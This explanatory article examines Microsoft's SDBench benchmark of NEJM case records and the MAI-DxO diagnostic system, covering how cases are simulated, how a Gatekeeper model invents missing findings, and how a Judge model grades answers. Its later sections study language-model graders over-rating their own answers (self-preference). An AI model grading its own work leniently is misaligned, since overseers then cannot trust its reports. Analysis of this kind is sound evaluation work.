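# Microsoft's benchmark of 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases for step-by-step diagnosis

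## The case reports, sequential diagnosis and the study's two versions

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, is a set of simulated medical cases that researchers at Microsoft built to test how well a physician or an AI system works towards a diagnosis. Its 304 cases come from hospital case reports in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else, and each test adds to a running bill. The researchers also built MAI-DxO, a system that directs a general language model (a text-generating AI such as OpenAI's GPT-5) through the roles of a panel of doctors. The journal Science published their comparison of MAI-DxO with physicians in October 2026. *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, reports that MAI-DxO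 running on GPT-5 found the right disease in 83% of the NEJM cases, while physicians who were free to look things up found it in 36%.

How much that gap means depends first on what sort of cases these are.

### Clinicopathological cases

All 304 are clinicopathological cases (CPCs) from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. These are published teaching cases in which a physician reasons towards a diagnosis that pathology or another decisive test then confirms. The hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* traces the idea to the physician Walter Cannon, who admired how a roommate at Harvard Law School learned from cases. Richard Cabot made the exercise part of third-year training at Harvard Medical School in 1900. According to the hospital's Russell Museum (2025), the early conferences took place in an amphitheatre every Thursday at noon. An expert went through a patient's history on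 stage while the audience questioned him about his methods. He committed to a diagnosis before hearing the autopsy result, which was the only definitive check at the time. In 1915 Cabot began mailing four cases a week to roughly 800 subscribers. The series moved in 1923 to the Boston Medical and Surgical Journal, which later became NEJM.

The modern version has the same basic structure. A guest physician gets the history and preliminary test results of a real, anonymous patient, and a pathologist then presents the confirmed diagnosis and the evidence for it. The printed Case Record is a lightly edited transcript of the meeting, according to *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), by Daniel McDuff and colleagues. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) lists the record's parts in their fixed order: the case presentation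 in text and images, the expert's candidate diseases and preferred diagnosis, further testing, and the final diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a median case description length of 1,036 words across 300 records from 2015 to 2023.

One of the easier cases to follow appears in the medical magazine Proto (2022). A woman had abdominal pain and trouble thinking, and her doctors noticed that lead poisoning could cause both. Her daughter in India had been supplying her with dietary supplements, which probably included a type of traditional medicine that often contains lead. Her blood lead level was more than 20 times normal.

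Cases like this reach the journal because someone at the hospital thought them worth teaching. Massachusetts General Hospital staff put cases forward on a form, *Proposal for NEJM CPC (Case Records of MGH)*, which has a space for the major teaching points and tick boxes for novelty: a rare or newly emerging disease, a new diagnostic tool, or a new therapy. Staff would have little to enter for an ordinary appendicitis, but common illnesses do get in, usually when they present oddly. In their first paper on SDBench, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) report final diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormone-like secretion from a tumour. *AI Consilium* explicitly warns against treating scores on such cases as a measure of performance in routine practice.

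The same selection also makes the cases tidy. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CPCs as real but highly curated, and intended to show an idealized process of reasoning. Every patient in the series has an illness that was eventually identified. A clinic also sees healthy people, and people who get better before anyone finds out what they had. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that SDBench has no healthy patients, so they could not measure false positives, meaning how often a system finds disease where there is none. CPCs are harder than ordinary practice because the diseases are rarer, but easier because there is always an answer to find, and the cases alone don't show which effect is larger.

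SDBench scores the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it. The pathologist Benjamin Castleman had different priorities for the case series in 1960, when he wrote that it was "less important to pinpoint the correct diagnosis" than to give a logical and instructive analysis, and that a wrong answer did not matter on a truly esoteric case.

### Choosing the next test

A *differential diagnosis* is the list of diseases that could explain what a doctor knows so far, usually with the most likely first. For an adult with cough and fever, it might be pneumonia, then influenza, then tuberculosis. Much of diagnostic skill lies in revising this list correctly, and two well-known errors interfere with that. *Anchoring* is keeping an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it, as when a doctor who first thought of a pulled muscle explains away each new sign of a heart attack. *Premature closure*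 is stopping too soon, as when a doctor sees pneumonia on an X-ray, prescribes an antibiotic and never looks for the tumour that blocked the airway.

Language models also make the first error, anchoring. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), retells an example from the Science paper. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Off-the-shelf GPT-5 (with a short standard prompt and without MAI-DxO) concentrated on nerve disease, ordered one test after another, and ended with an explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, and ordered a vitamin C level, which confirmed scurvy. The researchers picked this case to illustrate anchoring, so it doesn't show how often anchoring happens.

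*Sequential diagnosis* means choosing each question or test based on what earlier ones showed. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's first announcement of the work, gives a simple example in which a patient's cough and fever lead a clinician to order blood tests and a chest X-ray before diagnosing pneumonia. In the formal version of the idea, which comes from Bayesian probability and decision theory, the diagnostician estimates at each step how much each available test would improve the final decision, then orders the one whose expected information is worth its cost.

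In a case that Nori and colleagues ran in June 2025, a 63-year-old woman was short of breath and had swollen legs, and scans showed thickened soft tissue around her kidneys and aorta. MAI-DxO ranked IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder) first and Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of certain white blood cells) second. A cheap blood test measures the antibody IgG4, which tends to be high in IgG4-related disease.

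In a simplified example with invented numbers and only two candidate diagnoses, 70 of 100 patients like her have IgG4-related disease and 30 have Erdheim-Chester disease. The antibody is high in 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The test is therefore high in 56 patients with IgG4-related disease and 3 with Erdheim-Chester disease, and normal in the other 14 and 27.

- After a high result, the probability of IgG4-related disease rises from 70% to 56/59, about 95%.
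- After a normal result, it falls to 14/41, about 34%, and Erdheim-Chester disease takes the lead.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of how often each disease produces the result. The odds before this test are 70 to 30, and a normal level occurs in 20% of cases of the first disease and 90% of cases of the second, so the odds afterwards are 14 to 27.

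A diagnostician who always names the likelier disease is right in 70 of the 100 patients. With the blood test, that rises to 56 plus 27, or 83. If the blood test costs $50 and a definitive biopsy costs $3,000, biopsies for everybody give 100 right answers for $300,000. Blood tests for everybody, followed by biopsies for only the 41 patients with a normal result, give 97 right answers for $128,000. The three additional right answers cost $172,000, and whether they are worth it depends on what a wrong diagnosis would do to those three people. A blood test equally likely to be high in both diseases would leave the odds at 70 to 30, so it would not be worth buying for this decision at any price.

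In the actual run, the antibody level came back normal. MAI-DxO moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list, dropped IgG4-related disease to third behind lymphoma, and ordered a biopsy. Its summaries in that exchange give a ranking without probabilities, so the example shows only that the ranking changed in the direction Bayesian updating predicts. The normal value was also a synthetic finding, which the simulation makes up when the published case does not report the test.

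Programs that did calculate the probabilities date back to at least the 1960s. Nori and colleagues cite Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett's 1968 work, which they place in kidney medicine, and the Pathfinder system for pathology, which Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and others described in papers from 1984 to 1992. Horvitz, now at Microsoft, is the last author of the SDBench study. These systems reached expert level in narrow fields but were never widely used, largely because specialists had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. A language model doesn't need a table of these probabilities, but that also means there is no table for people to check.

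### What exams and case summaries leave out

Most tests of medical AI don't measure step-by-step diagnosis. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among the options, so the test-taker only has to recognize it. King and Nori wrote in 2025 that models had reached near-perfect scores on the United States medical licensing exam and similar tests within three years, which made it hard to tell good systems apart.

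A full case summary is a better test because the model has to produce the diagnosis itself. McDuff and colleagues tested their model this way on the NEJM series. But by the time a summary exists, someone has already decided what to ask the patient and which tests to run, and any unusual test it mentions is a clue to the suspected diagnosis. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*). Readers of a Case Record get the findings step by step, "in the manner of a mystery novel" (Proto, 2023), but they don't choose the next step.

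Buckley and colleagues broke 377 case presentations into a sequence of events, about eight per case, and gave them in order to OpenAI's model o3. After the first event, the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on o3's list in only 27% of cases. Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points between the first event and the fifth, a large gain from pre-selected information that the model did not have to seek out. But removing the normal findings that a doctor had specifically checked for, such as no swollen lymph nodes, lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked diagnosis by only 2 to 3 points across models, so hints of this kind seem to be a minor problem.

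Some cases also cannot be solved from the summary. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician reviewed 78 recent Case Records and excluded 17, mainly because the opening presentation did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis. The missing information might be a laboratory result that appears later in the article, and a test-taker who can order that test has a fair chance of solving the case.

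A diagnostician given a case summary has no tests to order, and so cannot waste money or stop investigating too early. SDBench makes both mistakes possible by withholding the case file and having a language model, the Gatekeeper, answer requests for findings.

### From preprint to Science paper

Microsoft announced SDBench and MAI-DxO on 30 June 2025, alongside a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. King and Nori said then that they were submitting the work for review and that neither the benchmark nor MAI-DxO was available to the public. The peer-reviewed paper came out in Science on 22 October 2026 under the same title, with many changes.

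| | Preprint, June 2025 | Science paper, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 304 NEJM cases | 304 NEJM cases, and 325 from emergency department records |
| Main model inside MAI-DxO | OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Physicians | Closed-book: no reference material | Closed-book, and open-book with reference works and the internet |
| Public access | None | Code is public; the clinical cases need a licence or credentials |

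The Science version includes open-book physicians, which addresses the most obvious complaint about the preprint, that its doctors had worked without textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The researchers had imposed that ban partly because the NEJM cases are online, answers included. The Science version also includes emergency department cases, which address the concern that the results rested entirely on one journal's teaching cases. The model, the test prices and the physicians' conditions all differ between the two versions, so a gap between a preprint figure and a Science figure has no single explanation, and the figures are not interchangeable.

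Two days after publication, Antipov noted that all 15 authors work at Microsoft and own its shares, and that no one outside had yet repeated the results. The project's web page, *SDBench* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, now links to the code and to five fully synthetic practice cases that anyone can run. A real replication requires a licence from the journal for the NEJM set, and training and a data use agreement for the hospital-record set.

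## How a published case becomes a step-by-step encounter

### Cases and opening summaries

Nori and colleagues built SDBench from 304 consecutive cases that NEJM published between 2017 and 2025. King and Nori say that the journal's publisher, NEJM Group, gave permission. Because the cases are consecutive, the team could not drop those that its models found hard or that were awkward to simulate. The eighteenth case of 2025 appeared on 26 June, which is a rate of about 37 a year. At that rate, 304 cases take a little over eight years, which fits a consecutive run from 2017 to 2025.

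Every encounter opens with a two- or three-sentence summary of the patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, after drugs against infection had not helped. Another describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever, low blood oxygen, and cloudy patches in his lungs on imaging. It also gives the share of his blood volume made up of red cells, 56.9%, which is well above normal.

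Some openings reveal more than others. The woman's consists of symptoms and one failed treatment, while the man's includes a scan, a laboratory value and a country, and the country matters if the illness might be an infection. On the project page for the 2026 release, Nori and colleagues say the opening summary does not reveal the diagnosis, and neither of these openings names a disease. Still, someone chose which facts to include. A full case summary involves far more of this preselection, so SDBench reduces it but does not eliminate it.

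### Three actions

From there the diagnostic agent, a physician or an AI system, can ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order a test, or name a diagnosis. Questions can take any form, but test orders must be specific, such as a complete blood count rather than "blood work".

An agent can diagnose only once, which ends the encounter. A second language model (the Judge) then grades the answer against the published one, and software adds up the cost of the tests. The agent must give a single diagnosis, whereas McDuff and colleagues, who used full summaries from the same journal, let their model list ten.

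In the preprint, AI systems could make several requests in one turn, as long as they did not mix questions with tests. Nori and colleagues instructed MAI-DxO to ask at most five questions or order at most three tests per turn. Physicians made their requests one at a time because that was easier in the chat window they used. Clinicians who reviewed the set-up thought bundling requests was more realistic, since patients prefer not to return for a separate blood draw each time a doctor thinks of another test.

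This difference in format could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers ran MAI-DxO with o3 both ways on the 56 most recent cases, which they had kept from the developers. Accuracy was 83.9% either way, but the average cost per case was $3,991 with single requests and $5,084 with bundles. A diagnostician who sees each result before choosing the next test can skip some tests, which here saved about a fifth of the cost. Any advantage from the format therefore went to the physicians, and only on cost.

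### From first question to biopsy

The preprint illustrates an encounter with the 29-year-old woman. *Case 14-2025* (Rahmati, Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025) presented her real case to NEJM's readers that May. The AI agent starts with broad questions, and the failed treatment already makes an ordinary throat infection less likely. Its questions become more specific until cancer seems the probable explanation. It pays for imaging only after that, followed by a biopsy and specialist studies, and then commits to a diagnosis. This order is sensible because questions cost little and are harmless, while a biopsy is expensive and can cause harm.

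A full transcript exists for the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, the rare build-up of white blood cells described in the previous section. Nori and colleagues ran her case on the day NEJM published it. Their transcript labels each answer as real if it came from the case text and synthetic if it did not. Physicians and models working on a case never see these labels.

MAI-DxO began with five questions about symptoms, medicines and past procedures. The answers showed that the woman had grown breathless over two months and needed three pillows to sleep. She was also thirsty and passing a lot of urine. She had started desmopressin, which reduces urine output, eight days earlier. The next five questions, about her eyes, joints, surroundings, habits and family, produced little useful information.

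In the third round, MAI-DxO asked why she was taking desmopressin and was told that hormone specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone shortage that causes heavy urination and is a well-known feature of Erdheim-Chester disease. It also asked about earlier scans and got detailed findings, including thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. It still ranked IgG4-related disease first.

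Then it ordered blood tests. The IgG4 level was 62 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range of 4 to 86, but two general markers of inflammation were raised. MAI-DxO now had Erdheim-Chester disease at the top of its list, so it ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidneys, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for BRAF V600E, a mutation common in that disease. All three results supported the diagnosis.

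| Round | Requests | Real answers | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five questions: symptoms, medicines, procedures | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Five questions: eyes, joints, exposures, habits, family | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Five questions: urine, earlier scans, other symptoms | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Three orders for blood tests | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Biopsy, leg X-rays, mutation test | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 12 |

More than half of the answers were synthetic. But the marks apply to whole answers, and some answers marked synthetic contain real details. One of them repeats the patient's two months of dry mouth, which an earlier answer had taken from the case text. The desmopressin may also have come from the case text.

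After MAI-DxO gave its first answer, the system's built-in confirmation step prompted it to confirm the diagnosis or request more tests. It repeated its answer, Erdheim-Chester disease, which was the published diagnosis.

### What the Gatekeeper reveals and what it refuses

In the preprint, the Gatekeeper is o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules, and the main one is that it may disclose only what a clinician could have learned from the question asked or the test ordered. It politely refuses requests that are too vague and gives no hints, diagnostic impressions or interpretation of results.

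The Gatekeeper may not interpret test results, because interpreting them is a large part of what SDBench is meant to measure. When the IgG4 level came back, the Gatekeeper gave the number and the normal range. MAI-DxO had to recognize that a normal value counted against its leading hypothesis. If the Gatekeeper had added that IgG4-related disease now looked unlikely, it would have done part of the diagnosis itself.

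SDBench works in text, so the results of scans and biopsies reach the agent already partly interpreted. An agent that asks about an MRI, for example, reads that there is extensive soft-tissue thickening around the kidneys. Someone has already looked at the images, noticed the abnormality and judged it worth reporting. The agent still has to work out the disease from the described findings, which is hard in these cases, but a doctor looking at the scan would also have to find the abnormality, as would a machine reading scans unaided in a hospital. Nori and colleagues list images as something to add later.

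Conversations with the patient are simplified too. When MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old to describe her problems in her own words, the reply included "orthopnea requiring three pillows" and "polydipsia", the medical terms for breathlessness when lying flat and excessive thirst. Few patients talk like that. Nori and colleagues compare the task to extracting information from a medical record, and they call the Gatekeeper an oracle about the patient. The Gatekeeper also answers candidly. In another case, a man being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer in hospital, and he admitted it when MAI-DxO asked, though a real patient might have denied it. SDBench therefore measures whether the diagnostician thinks of the right question, but not the skill of getting an honest and intelligible answer.

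The rules are strictest for *pathognomonic* findings, which by themselves practically prove one disease. The Gatekeeper gives these only when the agent requests the exact test that would confirm them, so the agent has to suspect the disease first and can't get the answer from a general work-up. In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO received the BRAF result after asking for that mutation by name, when the disease was already first on its list.

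The Gatekeeper is also supposed to withhold imaging until someone orders it, but the transcript shows a way around that rule. In the third round, MAI-DxO asked whether the patient had had any scans in recent months and what they had found, and the Gatekeeper replied with the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. The exchange is realistic, since any competent doctor would ask about old scans. But questions carry no test charge under the preprint's scoring rules, so MAI-DxO got the results of three expensive scans without the charges a physician would have incurred by ordering them. This affects the cost comparison more than the accuracy figures, though it is unclear how often it happened across the 304 cases.

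### Why "not available" was a clue

In early trials with physicians and models, a significant share of requests were for details or tests that were not in the published case report. The Gatekeeper at first answered these requests with "Not Available".

Answering "not available" when a case report lacks a test result gives information away. The report covers the tests that the patient's own doctors ordered and thought relevant, so the existence of a result shows what they were considering. If an agent asks for five unusual tests and is told that four are "not available", it can infer that the doctors thought the fifth was relevant before it reads the result. Nori and colleagues found that the policy signalled which requests departed from the original workup and discouraged reasonable alternative routes to the diagnosis.

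In the transcript, up to 12 of MAI-DxO's 21 requests would have come back empty under the old policy. In the last round, the leg X-rays would have been unavailable while the BRAF test had a result, so the agent could have inferred that the hospital was looking for a disease with that mutation. Buckley and colleagues found that hints about what doctors had checked added only 2 to 3 percentage points for models reading a prepared case. An agent that can choose which tests to request could probably learn more from such hints.

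The researchers therefore changed the Gatekeeper to invent results for anything missing from the case. These findings, whether numerical or descriptive, have to agree with the rest of the case, and the Gatekeeper doesn't mark them as invented. A physician who orders a sensible test that the hospital's doctors skipped now also gets a usable result.

### Can an invented result leak the diagnosis?

The Gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it invents a test result, which lets it match the result to the patient's disease. If the diagnosis were hidden, it might invent a normal result for a biopsy that should have shown Erdheim-Chester disease, and a well-chosen test would then lead the agent away from the correct diagnosis.

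The difficulty is deciding how strongly an invented test result should depend on the patient's true diagnosis. Real tests are unreliable to some degree, and an invented result can easily be too typical of the disease. In the previous section's hypothetical example of 100 patients, the diagnostician names IgG4-related disease after a high antibody level and Erdheim-Chester disease after a normal one, so the number of correct diagnoses depends entirely on how the Gatekeeper makes up the results.

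| How the Gatekeeper invents the antibody level | High among the 70 with IgG4-related disease | High among the 30 with Erdheim-Chester disease | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the real frequencies | 56 | 3 | 83 |
| Always the typical result for the patient's disease | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Always normal | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If the Gatekeeper always produces the textbook result, a mediocre test becomes a perfect one and the score rises by 17 points. No single response would look wrong to a reviewer, who would expect, for example, a high IgG4 level in a patient with IgG4-related disease.

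The last row is relevant to a difference in wording between the two versions of the study. In the preprint, synthetic findings are consistent with the case, and Nori and colleagues describe them as what the test would likely have found. The Science paper reportedly calls them "diagnostically neutral", which is a different aim. For a patient with Erdheim-Chester disease, a consistent X-ray shows the bone changes of that disease. A neutral X-ray would favour no diagnosis, but it is hard to say what it would show, since even a normal film is evidence against the disease. In the example, a Gatekeeper that always returned a normal antibody level would leave the diagnostician with 30 correct answers, compared with 70 from skipping the test and always naming the more common disease.

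Inventing consistent findings can make an agent's good guesses too easy to confirm, while returning normal findings can lead the agent to abandon them. Neutral answers work well for requests that have little to do with the diagnosis, such as a question about hobbies, but badly for a decisive test. The new wording might reflect a new policy or only a new description of the old one. If the policy did change, correct answers in the Science version depend less on helpful invented findings than those in the preprint.

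The preprint's Erdheim-Chester transcript shows how much invented test results could help MAI-DxO. Before ordering the final tests, MAI-DxO wrote that foamy cells positive for the protein CD68 and negative for the protein CD1a would prove its hypothesis, and that symmetrical hardening of the long bones would be highly suggestive. The Gatekeeper then invented a biopsy and X-rays with exactly these findings. It had also invented the normal IgG4 level that turned MAI-DxO towards the right disease. All three invented results pointed to the right diagnosis, and none had the ambiguity that real results often have.

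The invented findings probably did not decide the outcome in this case. The BRAF result was real and came from tissue the hospital had examined, so there was a real biopsy to find. MAI-DxO had also ranked Erdheim-Chester disease second before it saw any synthetic test result. One transcript, which the researchers chose because the case was new, cannot establish how the Gatekeeper usually behaves. But it does show that an agent can reach its diagnosis using evidence written by a model that could see the answer.

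Physicians used the same Gatekeeper and had equal access to its invented results, but this only partly protects the comparison between physicians and AI. Over-typical results help only those who think of the right disease and order a specific test for it. If MAI-DxO does that more often than physicians do, these results widen its lead. It would be useful to count how many correct diagnoses depended on synthetic findings, or to rerun the cases with a Gatekeeper that draws invented results at realistic error rates, but the preprint contains neither analysis.

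### What the check of 508 responses can exclude

In the preprint, a panel of physicians reviewed 508 Gatekeeper responses, some real and some synthetic, for inappropriate content, including clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretation beyond the objective result, and pathognomonic findings given too early. The panel flagged eight responses (1.6%) as potentially problematic but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

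Finding no leaks in 508 responses is good evidence that obvious leaks are rare. It is weaker evidence about whole cases, because an agent makes many requests per case and one leak may be enough to compromise the case. The usual upper limit on the leak rate is the rate at which a sample this size would have a 5% chance of containing no leaks. If each response leaks with probability *p*, the chance of no leak in 508 responses is (1 − *p*)^508. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 0.6% per response.

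At a rate of 0.6% per response, the chance of at least one leak in a case with 30 requests is 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^30, or roughly 16%. The chance is 12% for the 21 requests in the Erdheim-Chester run and 8% for the 14 or so that physicians averaged per case in the preprint. These are upper limits, and the true rate could well be zero. They also assume that responses leak independently. If leaks cluster in a few cases, the same rate per response would affect fewer cases, but a sample of 508 would then give a less precise estimate of the rate.

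The upper limit on the leak rate is higher for synthetic findings alone. The preprint does not give the number of synthetic responses among the 508, but if their share matched that of the Erdheim-Chester run, there were about 290. Zero leaks in 290 responses is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 1%.

Leaks of the kind the panel looked for could shift the scores of closely matched AI systems, but they could not have produced most of the difference between MAI-DxO and the physicians. Suppose the pessimistic figure is right and 16% of MAI-DxO's cases contained a leak. Even if every leak turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one and physicians never benefited at all, leaks would explain only 16 percentage points of a gap that was about 60 points in the preprint.

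The check offers little reassurance that the invented test results are not too typical of the disease. Reviewers who read responses one at a time can spot a reply that names the disease, but they cannot easily spot that tests come back positive slightly too often, since each positive result is plausible for that patient. Reading another 5,000 responses in the same way would not help much. Someone would have to compare how often invented results match what is typical of the disease with how often real results do.

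### The public release and its case sets

Outside researchers can examine some of this in the code that Microsoft released in 2026, which includes the prompts for the Gatekeeper and the Judge. Users choose a configuration, which fixes those two roles, and then add the model or diagnostic agent they want to test. Scores from two laboratories are comparable only if both used the same configuration, because a Gatekeeper that revealed more information would make every case easier. The default configuration runs a baseline agent on GPT-5, and users can have an AI coding agent carry out the whole evaluation.

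Anyone who wants to test the Gatekeeper on the cases behind the published results, for instance by changing how it invents findings, still has to meet the access terms for the NEJM or hospital cases. The hospital cases come from MIMIC, a database of de-identified patient records, through PhysioNet, a medical research data repository that requires users to obtain credentials. Nori and colleagues describe these cases on the project page as closer in form to discharge summaries. The five synthetic cases let people check that the software works. With only five cases, each diagnosis moves the score by 20 points, and Nori and colleagues say the set is not for reporting performance.

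The project page divides the cases into training, validation and test sets, and the published results cover validation and test combined. The preprint has only two groups, 248 cases that were open to the developers and 56 held-out cases. The two descriptions are consistent if the 248 are the validation set, as the preprint calls them, and the 56 are the test set. Together these make up the 304 cases on which both versions report, so the training set would consist of additional cases. This is an inference, because the project page gives no sizes for the sets, but taking the training cases from the 304 would conflict with the page's statement that results on training cases are not reported.

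On this reading, the developers designing MAI-DxO could consult 82% of the cases behind an AI system's headline NEJM score. The physicians in the preprint worked only on the other 18%.

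## How diagnoses are graded and tests are priced

SDBench relies heavily on language models to grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and to calculate the bill in dollars. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 graded the diagnoses as the Judge, and another step used a language model to match each test order to a price.

### Five grades

Doctors often describe the same illness in different words, so matching an answer's wording to the published diagnosis would reject many good answers. Nori and colleagues give the example of "bacterial endocarditis" and "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus", two names for an infection of the heart's inner lining that they say could lead to identical treatment. The Judge therefore has the full case file and uses a rubric written by physicians to compare the answer with the published diagnosis on core disease, cause, site in the body, level of detail and completeness.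 Accepted synonyms count as equal.

Suppose the published diagnosis is tuberculosis of the spine with an abscess in the psoas, a muscle beside the lower spine. These invented answers would earn the five grades:

| Grade | Invented answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pott's disease with a psoas abscess | Pott's disease is another name for spinal tuberculosis, and the answer is complete |
| 4 | Tuberculosis of the spine | Right disease, but without the abscess |
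| 3 | Staphylococcal infection of the spine | Right kind of disease, but the wrong bacterium, which needs different drugs |
| 2 | Collapsed vertebra | A possible effect of the disease, without its cause |
| 1 | Kidney stones | Wrong organ, and treatment for them would leave the infection to spread |

An answer more specific than the published one can also earn a 5, as long as the extra detail is directly related, such as a complication. Adding an unrelated disease to a correct answer lowers the grade to 3, which counts as wrong, so "tuberculosis of the spine and gout" would fail. This rule stops an agent from improving its chances by naming several diseases.

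### What the cut-off at 4 means

Grades of 4 and 5 count as correct in both the preprint and the project page for the 2026 release. The preprint's reason for including 4s is that a diagnosis graded 4 would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. A patient with spinal tuberculosis would get the same long course of drugs whether or not the diagnosis mentioned the abscess, although the abscess might still need draining. The endocarditis example is less clear-cut because doctors choose the antibiotic according to the bacterium, so two reasonable graders could disagree about whether a diagnosis that leaves out the bacterium deserves a 4 or a 3.

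"Accuracy" in SDBench is the share of cases in which, by the Judge's estimate, the diagnosis would probably have led to the right treatment. It has to be an estimate because no patients are treated in the simulation.

A different cut-off would measure something else. In the next table, two imaginary diagnosticians each work on 100 cases. The first gets 55 scores of 5, 25 of 4, 10 of 3, 6 of 2 and 4 of 1. The second gets 10 scores of 5, 10 of 4, 30 of 3, 25 of 2 and 25 of 1.

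| Lowest grade that counts as correct | What "accuracy" then means | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gave the published diagnosis in full | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| 4 (SDBench's rule) | Would have led to largely the right treatment | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 3 | Recognized the right kind of disease | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

I chose the invented grades so that the middle row roughly matches the preprint's scores for MAI-DxO and the physicians.

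The second diagnostician resembles a generalist who often recognizes the kind of disease and would refer the patient to the right specialist. That is useful in practice but gets no credit under SDBench's rule. How much a lower cut-off would narrow the actual gap depends on how many of the physicians' wrong answers scored three.

### Checking the Judge against physicians

To test the Judge, physicians at Microsoft also graded 112 answers to the 56 held-out cases. Half came from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, which answered every case, and half came from physicians, with one answer chosen at random for each case. The researchers reduced every grade to correct or incorrect. The Judge and the grading physicians disagreed on five answers, and in four of these the physicians thought the Judge was too strict.

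Agreement on 107 of 112 answers is 96%, but raw agreement can mislead. If nearly every answer is correct, two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nori and colleagues report kappas of 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the physicians' answers.

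The preprint gives no counts behind these values, but they can be narrowed down. If each answer had a single physician verdict, the two kappas fit only if three of the disagreements were about MAI-DxO's answers and two about the physicians'. This is one of two tables for MAI-DxO that fit:

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 49 | 0 |
| Judge: incorrect | 3 | 4 |

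The graders agree on 53 of 56 answers, or 94.6%. The Judge passes 49 and the physicians pass 52. By chance, both would pass an answer 49/56 × 52/56 = 81.2% of the time and both would fail it 7/56 × 4/56 = 0.9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82.1%, and kappa is (94.6 − 82.1) / (100 − 82.1), or 0.70.

With the same three disagreements, kappa changes a great deal with the share of correct answers:

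| Answers the physicians pass, out of 56 | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94.6% | 49.9% | 0.89 |
| 52 | 94.6% | 82.1% | 0.70 |
| 55 | 94.6% | 91.3% | 0.38 |

The lower kappa for MAI-DxO is therefore mostly a result of its high accuracy, and is only weak evidence that its answers were harder to grade. The 0.70 estimate is also imprecise because the sample has so few wrong answers, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.

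When comparing MAI-DxO with physicians, the effect on the scores matters more than kappa. Under either table that fits, replacing the Judge's verdicts with the physician graders' would change the gap between MAI-DxO and physicians on these answers by less than 6 percentage points. The check's main weakness is that the graders worked for Microsoft, whose system they were grading, and the preprint does not report whether they knew which answers were the system's.

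### Would an o3 Judge favour an o3 system?

The preprint uses o3 both to produce its main MAI-DxO results and to grade them. Language models sometimes grade their own output too generously, a fault known as self-preference. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers an average score of 0.907, while other models gave the same answers 0.856. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a specialized medical model, overrated its own answers by almost twice as much.

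Some of the measured self-preference comes from uncertainty rather than favouritism, because a grader that cannot tell whether an answer is right may pass it whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this uncertainty. A model can also be biased against its own answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B graded its own answers more harshly than models from other families did.

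If the Judge were biased toward MAI-DxO, it would pass answers that physician graders reject. In the validation, it did so at most once in 56 answers. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, which is still far too low to explain MAI-DxO's lead of about 60 points over physicians. The Judge also rejected two or three MAI-DxO answers that the physician graders accepted.

The sample had only four or five wrong MAI-DxO answers, though, so there were few chances to catch a lenient grader. The physicians' answers are a better test of leniency in general, because the human graders rejected 46 or 47 of them. The Judge passed at most one of those. GPT-4o-mini did much worse in *CLExEval*, where it passed nearly half of the answers that experts agreed were failures.

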